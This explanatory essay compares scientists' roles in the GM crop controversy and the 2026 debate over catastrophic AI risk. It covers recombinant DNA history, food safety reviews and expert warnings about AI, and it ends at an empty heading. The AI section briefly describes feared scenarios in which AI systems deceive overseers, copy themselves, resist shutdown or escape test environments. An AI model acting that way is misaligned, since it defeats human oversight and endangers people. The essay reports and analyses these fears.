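# Scientists' roles in the disputes over genetically modified crops and AI risk

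## The two disputes and who stands where in each

Genetically modified (GM) crops and artificial intelligence (AI) have both set off public disputes about their safety. The GM dispute was most intense in Europe in the late 1990s, when environmental and consumer groups warned against the products even though scientific reviewers had raised no safety concerns about them. The AI dispute reached a mass audience in 2026, when some of the field's best-known researchers, several of them employees of the companies that build the technology, warned that it could kill everyone. The two cases suggest that scientists have gone from reassuring a worried public to being worried themselves.

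### Genetically modified crops

A GM crop is one whose DNA scientists have altered by genetic engineering, and GM food is food made from such a crop. People have altered plants for at least 10,000 years by choosing which ones to sow again. Breeders later learned to cross selected parents, and to cause random mutations with radiation or chemicals and keep the useful ones. Genetic engineering instead inserts a particular gene, which may come from an unrelated species. The U.S. National Academies' report *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) traces the method to 1973, when Cohen and colleagues described how to cut DNA out of one organism and splice it into another.

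The bacterium *Agrobacterium tumefaciens* causes tumours in plants by inserting a piece of its own DNA into their cells. By the late 1970s researchers could replace the tumour-causing genes in that piece with a gene of their choice and let the bacterium deliver it into plant cells. They then grew whole plants from the altered cells, picked the ones in which the new gene worked, and crossed those with established varieties until most of the unwanted changes had gone. In the later 1980s the "gene gun", which fires DNA-coated specks of gold or tungsten into plant tissue, gave them another method.

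The first GM crop on sale was Calgene's Flavr Savr tomato, which was engineered to ripen slowly and reached shops after the 1994 growing season. Monsanto's soybeans, which survive the weedkiller glyphosate, and GM maize followed in 1996. *More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts global plantings of GM crops at 4 million acres in 1996 and more than 100 million in 2000. By 2015, GM varieties covered about 12 per cent of the world's cropland.

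Genetically modified ingredients entered food in the United States almost unnoticed. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *U.S. vs. EU* (2005) estimated that 75 per cent of the processed food on sale there contained them, and most Americans did not know how common they were. Raeburn, in *Clamor over Genetically Modified Foods Comes to the United States*, recalls that the mood changed after several years of near silence.

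Europeans reacted very differently to the same products, which arrived in 1996, the year scientists linked a fatal human brain disease to beef from cattle with "mad cow disease". Until then, British authorities had insisted that the cattle disease posed no threat to people. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology notes that when officials and scientists vouched for GM food, many Europeans heard the same kind of assurance. At a food summit in Rome that year, protesters pelted the US agriculture secretary with grain. According to Murphy and Levidow, large retailers removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe* cites an internal Monsanto document, leaked by Greenpeace in November 1998, that described an "ongoing collapse of public support" in Britain. Austria and Luxembourg banned crops that the European Union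 (EU) had approved, and the EU approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization that the halt broke trade rules; the Americans saw no scientific basis for it.

European countries differ on GM crops. *The Story of Genetically Modified Organisms in the United States and Europe* describes Spain as the most supportive of its European cases, Poland as steadfastly opposed and Britain as softening after extreme initial hostility. Even so, The New Atlantis' *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods* puts the land under GM crops in the United States at almost 600 times that in the EU, where the total is mostly Spanish maize and covers an area smaller than Greater London. Cultural attitudes to food are one explanation. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a Council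 on Foreign Relations workshop, instead stresses a recent change in how European politics handled risk in general.

### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss of human control. Researchers call a person's estimate of that probability "p(doom)". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a news explainer from September 2026, describes several ways people fear this could happen. People could use powerful AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. An AI system acting on its own could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down. Axios' nightmare scenario is a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, faster than humans can understand or contain.

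The worry is usually conditional. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined the company's board in September 2026, wrote that he expects a permanent loss of control if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task. The published estimates also refer to different outcomes. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team of alignment researchers at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has put the chance of AI causing extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean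 extinction. Axios observes that such a number can be shorthand for great uncertainty when people inside an AI laboratory use it.

For years, specialists debated AI risk among themselves. In 2025, the UN General Assembly gave the debate an official forum by creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. UN India's *AI explained* describes the panel as 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and have a scientific role, not a regulatory one. The panel published its first assessment in July 2026.

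Mass attention came two months later, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic, posted a warning on 8 September that drew over 110 million views. Newspapers reported the warning differently. The Cyprus Mail column *Not AI doom* (2026) quotes him as saying there is a "strong chance" that everyone could die within two years if progress does not slow. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* gives a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade.

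Within four days, Amodei had published an essay calling for slower improvement of AI models, and the heads of two rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, had endorsed it. All three men lead frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, around 400 scientists from 34 countries asked on 13 October for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks. By then, six large companies had signed a White House accord on safety measures, which was voluntary and had no formal means of enforcement.

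### The claimed reversal

Set out by party, the roles as people commonly state them look like this:

| Party | GM crops | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Safe: industry calls GM food as safe as conventional food | Dangerous: the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI want a slower pace |
| Scientific bodies | Safe: official reviews raise no safety concerns | Dangerous: the UN panel warns that safeguards cannot keep up |
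| Individual scientists | Safe, apart from some dissenters | Dangerous: Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of signatories |
| Campaign groups | Dangerous: environmental and consumer groups warn of unknown harms | Dangerous: groups such as the Future of Life Institute want the race reined in |
| Public | Dangerous in much of Europe; little concern in the United States | Dangerous: most Americans see a threat to humanity |
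| Governments | Safe in the United States; divided in Europe | Divided: some politicians want bans, others fear losing the race |

Only the groups in the top half of the table switch sides between the two disputes. Campaign groups call the technology dangerous in both, as does the public wherever the GM dispute caught on. Americans, the exception, are quiet about GM food but alarmed about AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that 63 per cent fear AI could end humanity. The US government has tended to favour the technology in both disputes. It fought the European halt on GM approvals, and in September 2026 President Trump's stated concern was what would happen "if we don't win AI". The EU member states that once blocked GM approvals have no obvious counterpart in the AI dispute so far. The bloc's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told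 Reuters in October that its existing AI law is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

The one-word verdicts also hide differences in what people are asking for. A campaigner who called GM food dangerous typically wanted it off the market, or at least off supermarket shelves. Amodei wants his company and its competitors to keep building models but improve them more slowly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, wants more than that. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, the institute's response to the September debate at the UN, welcomed calls for pacing but said the urgency of the situation requires practical solutions.

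The table's rows also overlap more for AI than they appear to. Joelle Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind and a member of the UN's scientific panel. Asked about Coxon, she said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. She counts as a developer, an individual scientist and a member of a scientific body, and her remark contradicts the verdict the table gives for each.

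The cell for scientific bodies is the one most likely to mislead. Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, said in July that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, in the wording of dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. This means scientists don't know enough to rule out catastrophe, which is a weaker claim than that it is likely. The US National Academies have issued reports on AI and work, biotechnology and cybersecurity, but Kearney's (2026) survey of their work, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, contains no verdict on extinction.

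NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years* quotes the Alan Turing Institute in Britain as seeing, in September, a "realistic possibility" that superintelligent systems will emerge in five years. The headline combines this with a separate remark by the institute, that humans could lose control if AI systems act faster than organisations can respond and devise strategies that institutions cannot evaluate.

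### What a scientific consensus is, and what it is not

A scientific consensus is broad agreement among the scientists competent on a question, reached by weighing evidence and stated for a defined claim. People most often drop the last condition. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology wrote in 2005 of a general scientific consensus that GM products awaiting European approval posed no food safety or environmental risks. *Claims of scientific consensus on GM are baseless*, from the campaign site GMWatch, disputes a much narrower claim, that GM food now on the market carries no greater risk than conventional food. The narrower claim leaves out the environment and future products, and it compares GM food with conventional food, which also carries some risk. Evidence could support the narrower claim without supporting the broader one.

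Food & Water Europe's *The So Called Scientific Consensus* (2020) objects that advocates of GM crops invoke a consensus on "safety" without saying which aspect of safety they mean, and credit scientific bodies with the opinions of individuals. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't rule out agreement on a narrower claim, and advocates do rest their case on the right kind of evidence. Genetic Literacy Project's *20 points of broad scientific consensus on GE crops* (2013) defines consensus as the conclusions that scientists draw from thousands of experimental results. No comparable body of results exists for human extinction by AI. Researchers can test whether a system deceives its overseers or escapes a sealed test environment, but they must extrapolate from there to extinction. In September 2026, Bengio likewise separated what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly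 extrapolate", where experts still disagree.

A majority in a poll may not amount to a consensus, because a poll counts individual opinions and the respondents need not have examined the same evidence, or any. In October 2026 Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report of the results, states that about 64 per cent found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Almost half of the same group expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of surveyed researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. This is a policy preference rather than a judgement about evidence, and it depends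 on how much risk a person will accept as well as on how much there is.

Famous scientists' opinions carry weight because of their record, but famous scientists also disagree with each other. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton and Bengio signed the October letter, while LeCun did not and attributes the recent security incidents mainly to engineering failures. On 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, asked its president to declare AI an emergency, and the number of signatories later grew to almost 200. Their letter gives the views of those mathematicians, and reporting it as the academy's own position would repeat the error that Food & Water Europe finds in its opponents. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* describes its signatories as having no significant involvement with AI companies,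 which helps protect them from suspicion of commercial interest. However, their direct evidence comes from mathematics, and they are inferring the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons from it.

When Monsanto spoke about its own products, it had a commercial interest in public confidence. Anthropic's interest is harder to judge, since a warning might scare customers away or advertise how powerful its product is. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's remarks, made weeks before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion, as fear marketing. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026), written for the think tank Chatham House, advises taking Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing.

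Some documents fit more than one of these categories. Hinton, Bengio and more than 20 co-authors wrote a paper on a possible "intelligence explosion", in which years of AI progress would suddenly be compressed into months. MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026) lists Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the co-authors. The paper is a scientific argument by named people, some with a stake in the subject, who acknowledge that the consequences are uncertain.

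The table leaves several questions open. Did the bodies that cleared GM food clear the technology as a whole or only the products they reviewed, and how many competent scientists disagreed? Do AI researchers as a group expect catastrophe, or is that mainly the view of those who sign letters? If the table is accurate, must someone who told GM sceptics to listen to the scientists now listen to Hinton? When a company warns about its own product, is it being candid or trying to sell it, and does the warning in either case give the company a say in what the rest of the world must accept?

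## What scientists have said about genetic engineering, from the 1974 moratorium to agreement on food safety

Molecular biologists raised the first public alarm about genetic engineering, twenty years before the first GM food went on sale. They were worried about their own experiments and asked colleagues everywhere to stop some of them. By the end of the 1970s their leader, Paul Berg, was telling the US government that the resulting rules were stricter than the evidence warranted. So the scientists who vouched for GM food in the 1990s came from a profession that had already concluded that most of its early fears about genetic engineering were misplaced.

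### The alarm of 1974

In the early 1970s Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was joining DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, to DNA from other sources, making what biologists call recombinant DNA. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Robert Pollack of the Cold Spring Harbor laboratory worried about what would happen if these molecules got into *Escherichia coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put them there, but he held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. He also knew that many of the people now handling viruses were biochemists, who thought of them as reagents and did not take a microbiologist's precautions.

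By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had built a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, and used it to make *E. coli* resistant to the antibiotic tetracycline. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards of such work, and the Academy's president asked Berg for help.

In a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour-causing ones, to plasmids and similar elements that copy themselves. They asked only that researchers think carefully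 before cloning ordinary animal DNA, which often contains sequences resembling those of tumour viruses. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the work, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

The eleven scientists who called for the 1974 moratorium warned that *E. coli* swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so new DNA might spread from a laboratory culture into people, animals or plants with unpredictable effects. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since hardly any experiments had measured the hazard. They accepted that the pause would delay some worthwhile research and perhaps end it. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine, all researchers observed the moratorium,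 which was the first of its kind in the history of science.

The scientists who called for the 1974 moratorium were more like Hinton and Bengio than like the officials who later cleared GM food. Cohen and Boyer had helped to invent the method they were warning about, no accident had yet happened, and the group was inferring what the technique might do from how it worked. But their request was easier to act on than most warnings about AI, because they asked for a pause on specific experiments that they could stop doing themselves.

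### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. The National Academies' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology* records that some participants wanted no rules at all, while others thought the dangers required restrictions. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume behind suitable barriers.

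Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) argued in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that containment should match the estimated risk. The lowest of four levels required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench. The highest required air locks, showers on leaving, and filters or incinerators for the exhaust air. The participants had most confidence in biological barriers, meaning bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, carrying plasmids that could not move to other hosts. They thought such organisms could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. A few experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of a culture that made a harmful product.

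The participants wrote that later research might show many of the hazards to be less serious or less probable than they suspected, and they wanted strict standards at the start that scientists could loosen as evidence came in. They also thought that large-scale use of the method in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems, and they wanted to know how engineered organisms survive in nature before anyone tried it. They conceded that molecular biologists did not usually do this kind of research, which would require people who studied bacterial infection and ecology.

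An NIH committee turned the Asilomar principles into rules. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975, insisted on a public hearing before he issued them, which many scientists resented. He wrote drily in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the committee had "finally succeeded in scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". The guidelines graded laboratories from P1, which required ordinary good practice, to P4, for facilities that handle the deadliest known germs. They also graded the bacteria, and the middle grade required a strain so weakened that on average one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH also prohibited deliberately releasing engineered organisms into the environment.

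The rules were binding only on researchers with NIH funding. Fredrickson had no power over private companies, and he worried that states and cities would fill the gap with their own rules.

### The dispute in Cambridge

On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, packed City Hall for a hearing on Harvard University's plan to build a recombinant DNA laboratory. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* describes the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, as a longtime enemy of the university who had once proposed paving Harvard Yard to make a car park. He warned that scientists might make something that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator". A residents' committee claimed that an accident could be worse than a nuclear explosion, because an explosion would at least kill people quickly.

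Scientists were on both sides of the dispute. In *Current Opinion* (1976), the Boston chapter of Science for the People, a radical science group, reported that the council had voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments in the P3 and P4 classes. The group thought the council had restricted the wrong experiments. It argued that nobody had measured the difference in danger between the classes, so the supposedly safer work, done in laboratories with almost no physical barriers, might expose residents to more risk. It wanted a national halt until there were democratic procedures for deciding such questions. It also complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers at the hearings, including the opponents.

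The council extended the moratorium for another three months and appointed a board of citizens to advise it. According to Cambridge Day, the board included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician, none of whom had experience in biological research. Harvard and MIT researchers set up counters in the street and brought the council's representatives into their laboratories. The board sat like a jury and heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people. It concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

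In February 1977 the council made almost all of its recommendations law. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci's amendment to ban the work failed, and that Vellucci then voted with everyone else to allow it. Cambridge Day credits the outcome to both the evidence for the research and its supporters' more polished case, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early experiments, thinks people were both too afraid and not afraid enough. He says they argued almost entirely about accidental escape and ignored the possibility that someone would deliberately use the technique as a weapon.

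### Why the government relaxed the rules

By 1977 the scientists who had asked for caution were trying to keep it from becoming law. Members of the 95th Congress, which sat in 1977 and 1978, introduced a dozen bills to regulate DNA research, some with heavy penalties. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to halt all of the research. Scientists and their professional organisations lobbied hard against the bills, and none passed. The dispute that year looked much like the one over GM food twenty years later, with environmental campaigners raising the alarm and molecular biologists resisting them.

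Fredrickson decided within six months that his guidelines needed rewriting. He thought the molecular biologists who drafted them should have brought in specialists on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was to cause an epidemic. K-12 had lived in laboratories for decades and was unlikely to colonise a human bowel. Researchers also tested the risk directly, after an opponent failed in court to block the study. A team at the NIH under Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

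The revision nevertheless took until January 1979, because every change had to pass through hearings, legal review and public comment. The new rules exempted many experiments that scientists now judged harmless and lowered the containment required for others. They also added more non-scientists to the advisory committee. Another revision in January 1980 eased the physical containment required for some experiments with K-12, a strain that researchers used in about 80 per cent of studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

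Berg (1979) explained his change of mind in a letter to Fredrickson. In 1974 he and his colleagues had imagined researchers using many *E. coli* strains, including some that could establish themselves in the gut. He doubted that they would have raised the issue "in the manner we did" if they had known that K-12 would become the standard strain and prove so secure. His change of mind covered only K-12 and the plasmids and viruses used with it. He did not say that the pause had been wrong, and he supported Fredrickson's proposal to keep some containment for nearly all K-12 work.

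Self-interest may have helped persuade scientists that the rules could go. The rules were slow and irritating, and critics complained to Fredrickson that scientists who wanted them gone had organised a letter-writing campaign. But the same scientists had accepted a pause in 1974 even though they lost time and priority, and the change since then was that people had run the experiments. Fredrickson, who wrote that uncertainty about a risk is "a compelling reason for caution", thought the first response had been right and regretted only what he called the overreaction to it.

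### From the laboratory to the field

None of this evidence showed that engineered plants would be safe to grow outdoors or to eat. We can learn little about an organism designed to live in a field from a bacterium that dies outside a flask. The question of outdoor safety arose in March 1980, when Stanford researchers asked the NIH for permission to test maize that carried DNA from bacteria and yeast. The NIH and the Department of Agriculture approved the trial, but nobody carried it out.

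In September 1982 a group at the University of California at Berkeley asked the NIH for permission to spray plants with bacteria from which it had deleted the genes that help frost to form. The NIH approved the trial after seven months. The Foundation on Economic Trends, run by the campaigner Jeremy Rifkin, sued, and a federal court stopped the trial because the NIH had not properly considered how the trial would affect the environment.

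A 1984 congressional report concluded that releasing genetically engineered organisms into the environment was unlikely to cause severe damage, but that nobody could quantify the risk. In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences white paper found no evidence that recombinant DNA methods create unique hazards, and it held that regulators should judge an organism by its properties, not by the process that produced it. In 1988 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, agreed that ecological disruption was unlikely but thought it could be extremely severe if it happened.

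The white paper's position has shaped most official assessments since. If the process carries no special danger, safety is a question about each particular plant rather than about genetic engineering as a whole.

### How the food assessments worked

The agreement on GM food rests on tests of the crops themselves. The fullest review is the National Academies' 2016 report. A committee of 20 people from fields including toxicology, plant breeding, ecology, economics, law and sociology examined almost 900 publications, heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 public comments. The US Department of Agriculture, three private funds and the Academy paid for the review. The committee compared GM foods on the market with their conventional counterparts in four ways.

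Researchers had fed GM and non-GM food to rodents and compared the animals' health. The committee acknowledged that many of these trials were poorly designed, and that they used small groups, which could miss a real difference or produce a statistically significant one that had no biological meaning. It still judged that the large number of studies, taken together, showed that the food had not harmed the animals.

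*Prevalence and impacts of genetically engineered feedstuffs on livestock populations* (Van Eenennaam and Young, 2014) drew on farm records covering more than 100 billion animals. American farmers switched their livestock to GM feed within a few years of 1996, and the animals' health and growth did not deteriorate. Most of the animals in the records were chickens, which farmers slaughter at a few weeks old, so the records are better evidence against short-term harm than against long-term harm.

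Chemical analysis came next, in which developers compare the nutrients and other compounds in a GM plant with those in a close relative without the new gene. Some differences are statistically significant, but regulators have considered them to be within the range found among ordinary varieties. Newer methods measure thousands of genes, proteins and small molecules at once, and in most cases the differences they have found are also small compared with natural variation.

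The committee also compared disease rates in the United States and Canada, where people have eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where people have eaten very little. If GM food caused a common disease, its incidence should have risen faster in North America. The committee found no such pattern for cancers, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, coeliac disease, autism or food allergies. Coeliac disease, for instance, rose on both sides of the Atlantic, and in the United States the rise began before GM crops arrived. Such a comparison can reveal a large effect on a common illness but could easily miss a small one, and the committee acknowledged several sources of bias in the data.

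Allergy testing has caught a danger in a genetically engineered crop. No animal test reliably predicts human food allergy, so developers check whether a new protein resembles a known allergen and, if it does, test it on people who have that allergy. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred put a Brazil-nut gene into soybeans to improve them as animal feed. Nordlee, Taylor, Townsend and colleagues (1996), in *Identification of a Brazil-nut allergen in transgenic soybeans*, found that serum from people with Brazil-nut allergy reacted to the soybeans, and the company abandoned them. Critics can cite the case to show that genetic engineering can make a food more dangerous, while supporters can point out that testing found the danger before the food was sold.

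The European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010) is more often cited but less informative. It summarises 50 projects that received about €200 million in EU grants. Its overview counts these together with earlier work, more than 130 projects over 25 years, and concludes that GM organisms are "not per se more risky" than conventional breeding. Only ten of the 50 projects are listed under food safety, and several of those developed ways to detect GM ingredients. Others dealt with rubber, biofuels and communication by students. A legal notice attributes the views to the authors alone. The Commission's announcement, as Farm Progress reported it, said there was "no scientific evidence" of higher risks, which is a weaker claim than that the risks are equal. The volume is a useful summary of what funded scientists concluded, but it did not weigh the whole literature as the American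 committee did.

The World Health Organization (2014) holds in *Frequently asked questions on genetically modified foods* that regulators must assess GM foods one at a time, because different products contain different genes inserted in different ways. It therefore makes no general judgment about GM food, but it considers the products on the international market, which have passed such assessments, unlikely to endanger health.

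Reviews outside the official bodies have reached similar conclusions. Nicolia, Manzo, Veronesi and colleagues (2014), in *An overview of the last 10 years of genetically engineered crop safety research*, collected 1,783 publications from 2002 to 2012 and found no significant hazard directly connected with GM crops.

### What the agreed claim covers

Scientists agree that the approved GM foods people now eat are no riskier than their conventional counterparts, and that each new one needs its own assessment. The American committee stressed that any new food, GM or not, may have subtle effects that careful study misses, and that some effects take years to develop. It refused to make sweeping statements about GM crops as a class, partly because only two engineered traits, herbicide resistance and insect resistance, were in wide use. Evidence about those two is of little use in judging a plant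 with altered nutritional content.

Much of the dispute over GM crops concerns issues other than food safety. The same committee examined many of these issues, and its findings on them are far less favorable to the industry than its conclusion about food safety.

| Question | What the National Academies' committee found |
|---|---|
| Herbicide use | The weight of herbicide per hectare fell when farmers first adopted resistant crops, but the fall generally did not last. Weight is in any case a poor guide to harm, since herbicides differ in toxicity. |
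| Resistant weeds | In many places weeds have evolved resistance to glyphosate, which most GM crops tolerate. |
| Resistant insects | Insects adapted slowly where rules required a high toxin dose and nearby plots of ordinary plants. Elsewhere they adapted faster, and resistant pink bollworm is widespread in India. |
| Yields | Insect-resistant crops lose less to pests, but US yields have not grown faster than before. |
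| Seed supply | Farmers in the United States and Brazil have fewer non-GM varieties to choose from. |
| Seed ownership | Patents, on GM and non-GM crops alike, let wealthy institutions limit access for small farmers and breeders. |
| Farm structure | Growers have mostly gained, but unevenly. Lasting gains for small farmers depend on credit, advice and markets. |

Some critics call it artificial to separate the food from the way farmers grow it. They have a point about glyphosate, since a crop engineered to survive a weedkiller is of little use without it. Expert bodies disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it in 2015 as probably carcinogenic to humans, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) later concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer risk. A person can accept the consensus on food and oppose GM crops because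 of the weedkiller, the patents or the effect on small farms, without contradicting any finding in the report.

### The scientists who deny a consensus

In October 2013 the European Network of Scientists for Social and Environmental Responsibility, a group critical of GM crops, published a statement that there was no scientific consensus on their safety. It gathered about 300 signatures and appeared in a journal as Hilbeck, Binimelis, Defarge and colleagues (2015), *No scientific consensus on GMO safety*. The signatories held that the evidence was too scarce and contradictory to establish either safety or harm.

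Critics cite *A literature review on the safety assessment of genetically modified plants* (Domingo and Giné Bordonaba, 2011), which found about as many research groups raising serious concerns as finding GM plants as safe as ordinary ones. They add that companies or their associates had produced most of the reassuring studies. Defenders answer that a tally of groups counts weak studies the same as strong ones. If a feeding trial compares a hundred measurements between two sets of rats, about five will differ by chance alone under the usual statistical standard. *Published GMO studies find no evidence of harm when corrected for multiple comparisons* (Panchin and Tuzhikov, 2017) reanalysed several widely cited studies that had reported harm and found that the effects disappeared after allowing for this. The tally does show that individual papers disagree, which defenders of GM food sometimes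 omit, but it doesn't show that the disagreement holds up under scrutiny.

The signatories also point out that nobody has followed people who eat GM food and compared them with people who do not. The American committee conceded that it had no such long-term studies and used the comparison between continents instead. Researchers in the United States would have struggled to find a clean comparison group, because most processed food there contains GM ingredients and for a long time labels did not show this. Defenders reply that regulators demand no such study for a new conventional variety. That is a fair answer to the claim that GM food is riskier than other food, but it does not help someone who wants proof that GM food is harmless.

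The signatories say that advocates exaggerate official endorsements. They are largely right about the European Commission's volume, but the objection is weaker against the American review, which came out later and described its method and weaknesses. The signatories also stress disagreement over environmental effects. The two camps differ little on this point, since the American committee reported that the complexity of long-term environmental change often prevented definite conclusions.

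The statement was open to physicians, lawyers and social scientists as well as toxicologists, so not all of its 300 signatories were competent judges of food safety. The same is true of the more than 100 Nobel laureates who signed a letter in favour of GM crops in 2016, and of the 88 per cent of American scientists who called GM food safe in a 2015 survey. The consensus rests instead on the compatible conclusions of independent panels that examined the evidence. A minority can dissent without undermining that consensus, provided it covers only the narrow claim.

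### The Séralini study

The most famous evidence against GM food came from a French study, *Long term toxicity of a Roundup herbicide and a Roundup-tolerant genetically modified maize* (Séralini, Clair, Mesnage and colleagues, 2012). It followed 200 rats for two years, whereas such trials usually last 90 days. Some rats ate Monsanto's NK603 maize in one of three proportions, grown with or without the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup. Others ate ordinary maize and drank water containing Roundup. The controls had neither GM maize nor Roundup. Each group had ten males and ten females.

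The researchers reported that treated females died two to three times as often as controls and developed more mammary tumours. Photographs of rats with very large tumours spread around the world. Journalists who wanted to see the paper before publication had to promise not to consult other scientists, so the first reports appeared without independent comment. Kenya banned imports of GM food that November and did not lift the ban until 2022.

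The main criticism is that the groups of rats were too small. Two of the ten control females died early, against as many as seven of ten in some treated groups, but with so few animals a couple of deaths either way changes the comparison. International guidelines for cancer trials call for at least 50 animals of each sex per group. Having nine treated groups also made it more likely that at least one would show a bad result by chance. The strain of rat, Sprague-Dawley, often develops tumours by the age of two whatever it eats. Harm did not rise steadily with the dose, which the researchers attributed to hormonal effects that need not follow the dose. EFSA concluded within weeks that the design and analysis were inadequate for a safety assessment.

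Séralini replied that he had set out to study general toxicity, not cancer, and that Monsanto had used the same strain of rat in its own 90-day trial and analysed only ten animals per group for some measurements. This does more to weaken Monsanto's trial than to defend his, because if ten animals are too few to show harm, they are also too few to give much assurance of safety. The American committee later said something similar about feeding trials in general.

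In November 2013 the editor of Food and Chemical Toxicology retracted the paper on the grounds that its results were inconclusive. He had found no fraud and did not call the data incorrect. Many scientists who thought the study was poor were uneasy about the retraction, because journals normally retract papers for misconduct or serious error, and many inconclusive papers are never retracted. Critics also noted that the journal had recently given an editorial post to a former Monsanto scientist, though the editor denied that the scientist had played any part in the decision. Environmental Sciences Europe republished the study in June 2014, but this did not strengthen the evidence, because the journal relied on the first journal's scientific review instead of conducting its own.

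Two larger trials later tested the maize that Séralini had fed to rats. The European Union paid for a two-year experiment, with 50 rats of each sex in each group of the cancer study. Steinberg, van der Voet, Goedhart and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies on the glyphosate-resistant genetically modified maize NK603 in Wistar Han RCC rats*, found no harm from the maize, whether or not it had been sprayed with glyphosate. A six-month trial funded by the French government also found no meaningful effect. Neither trial repeated Séralini's experiment exactly, because both used a different strain of rat and neither gave rats Roundup in their drinking water.

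The safety of the weedkiller glyphosate remains in dispute. In *Carcinogenic effects of long-term exposure from prenatal life to glyphosate and glyphosate-based herbicides in Sprague–Dawley rats*, Panzacchi, Tibaldi, De Angelis and colleagues (2025) reported that rats given glyphosate, in groups of about 50 of each sex, developed more tumours of several kinds. The experiment did not involve GM maize, and farmers also spray glyphosate on land used for conventional crops.

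## What AI researchers say about catastrophe and how far they agree

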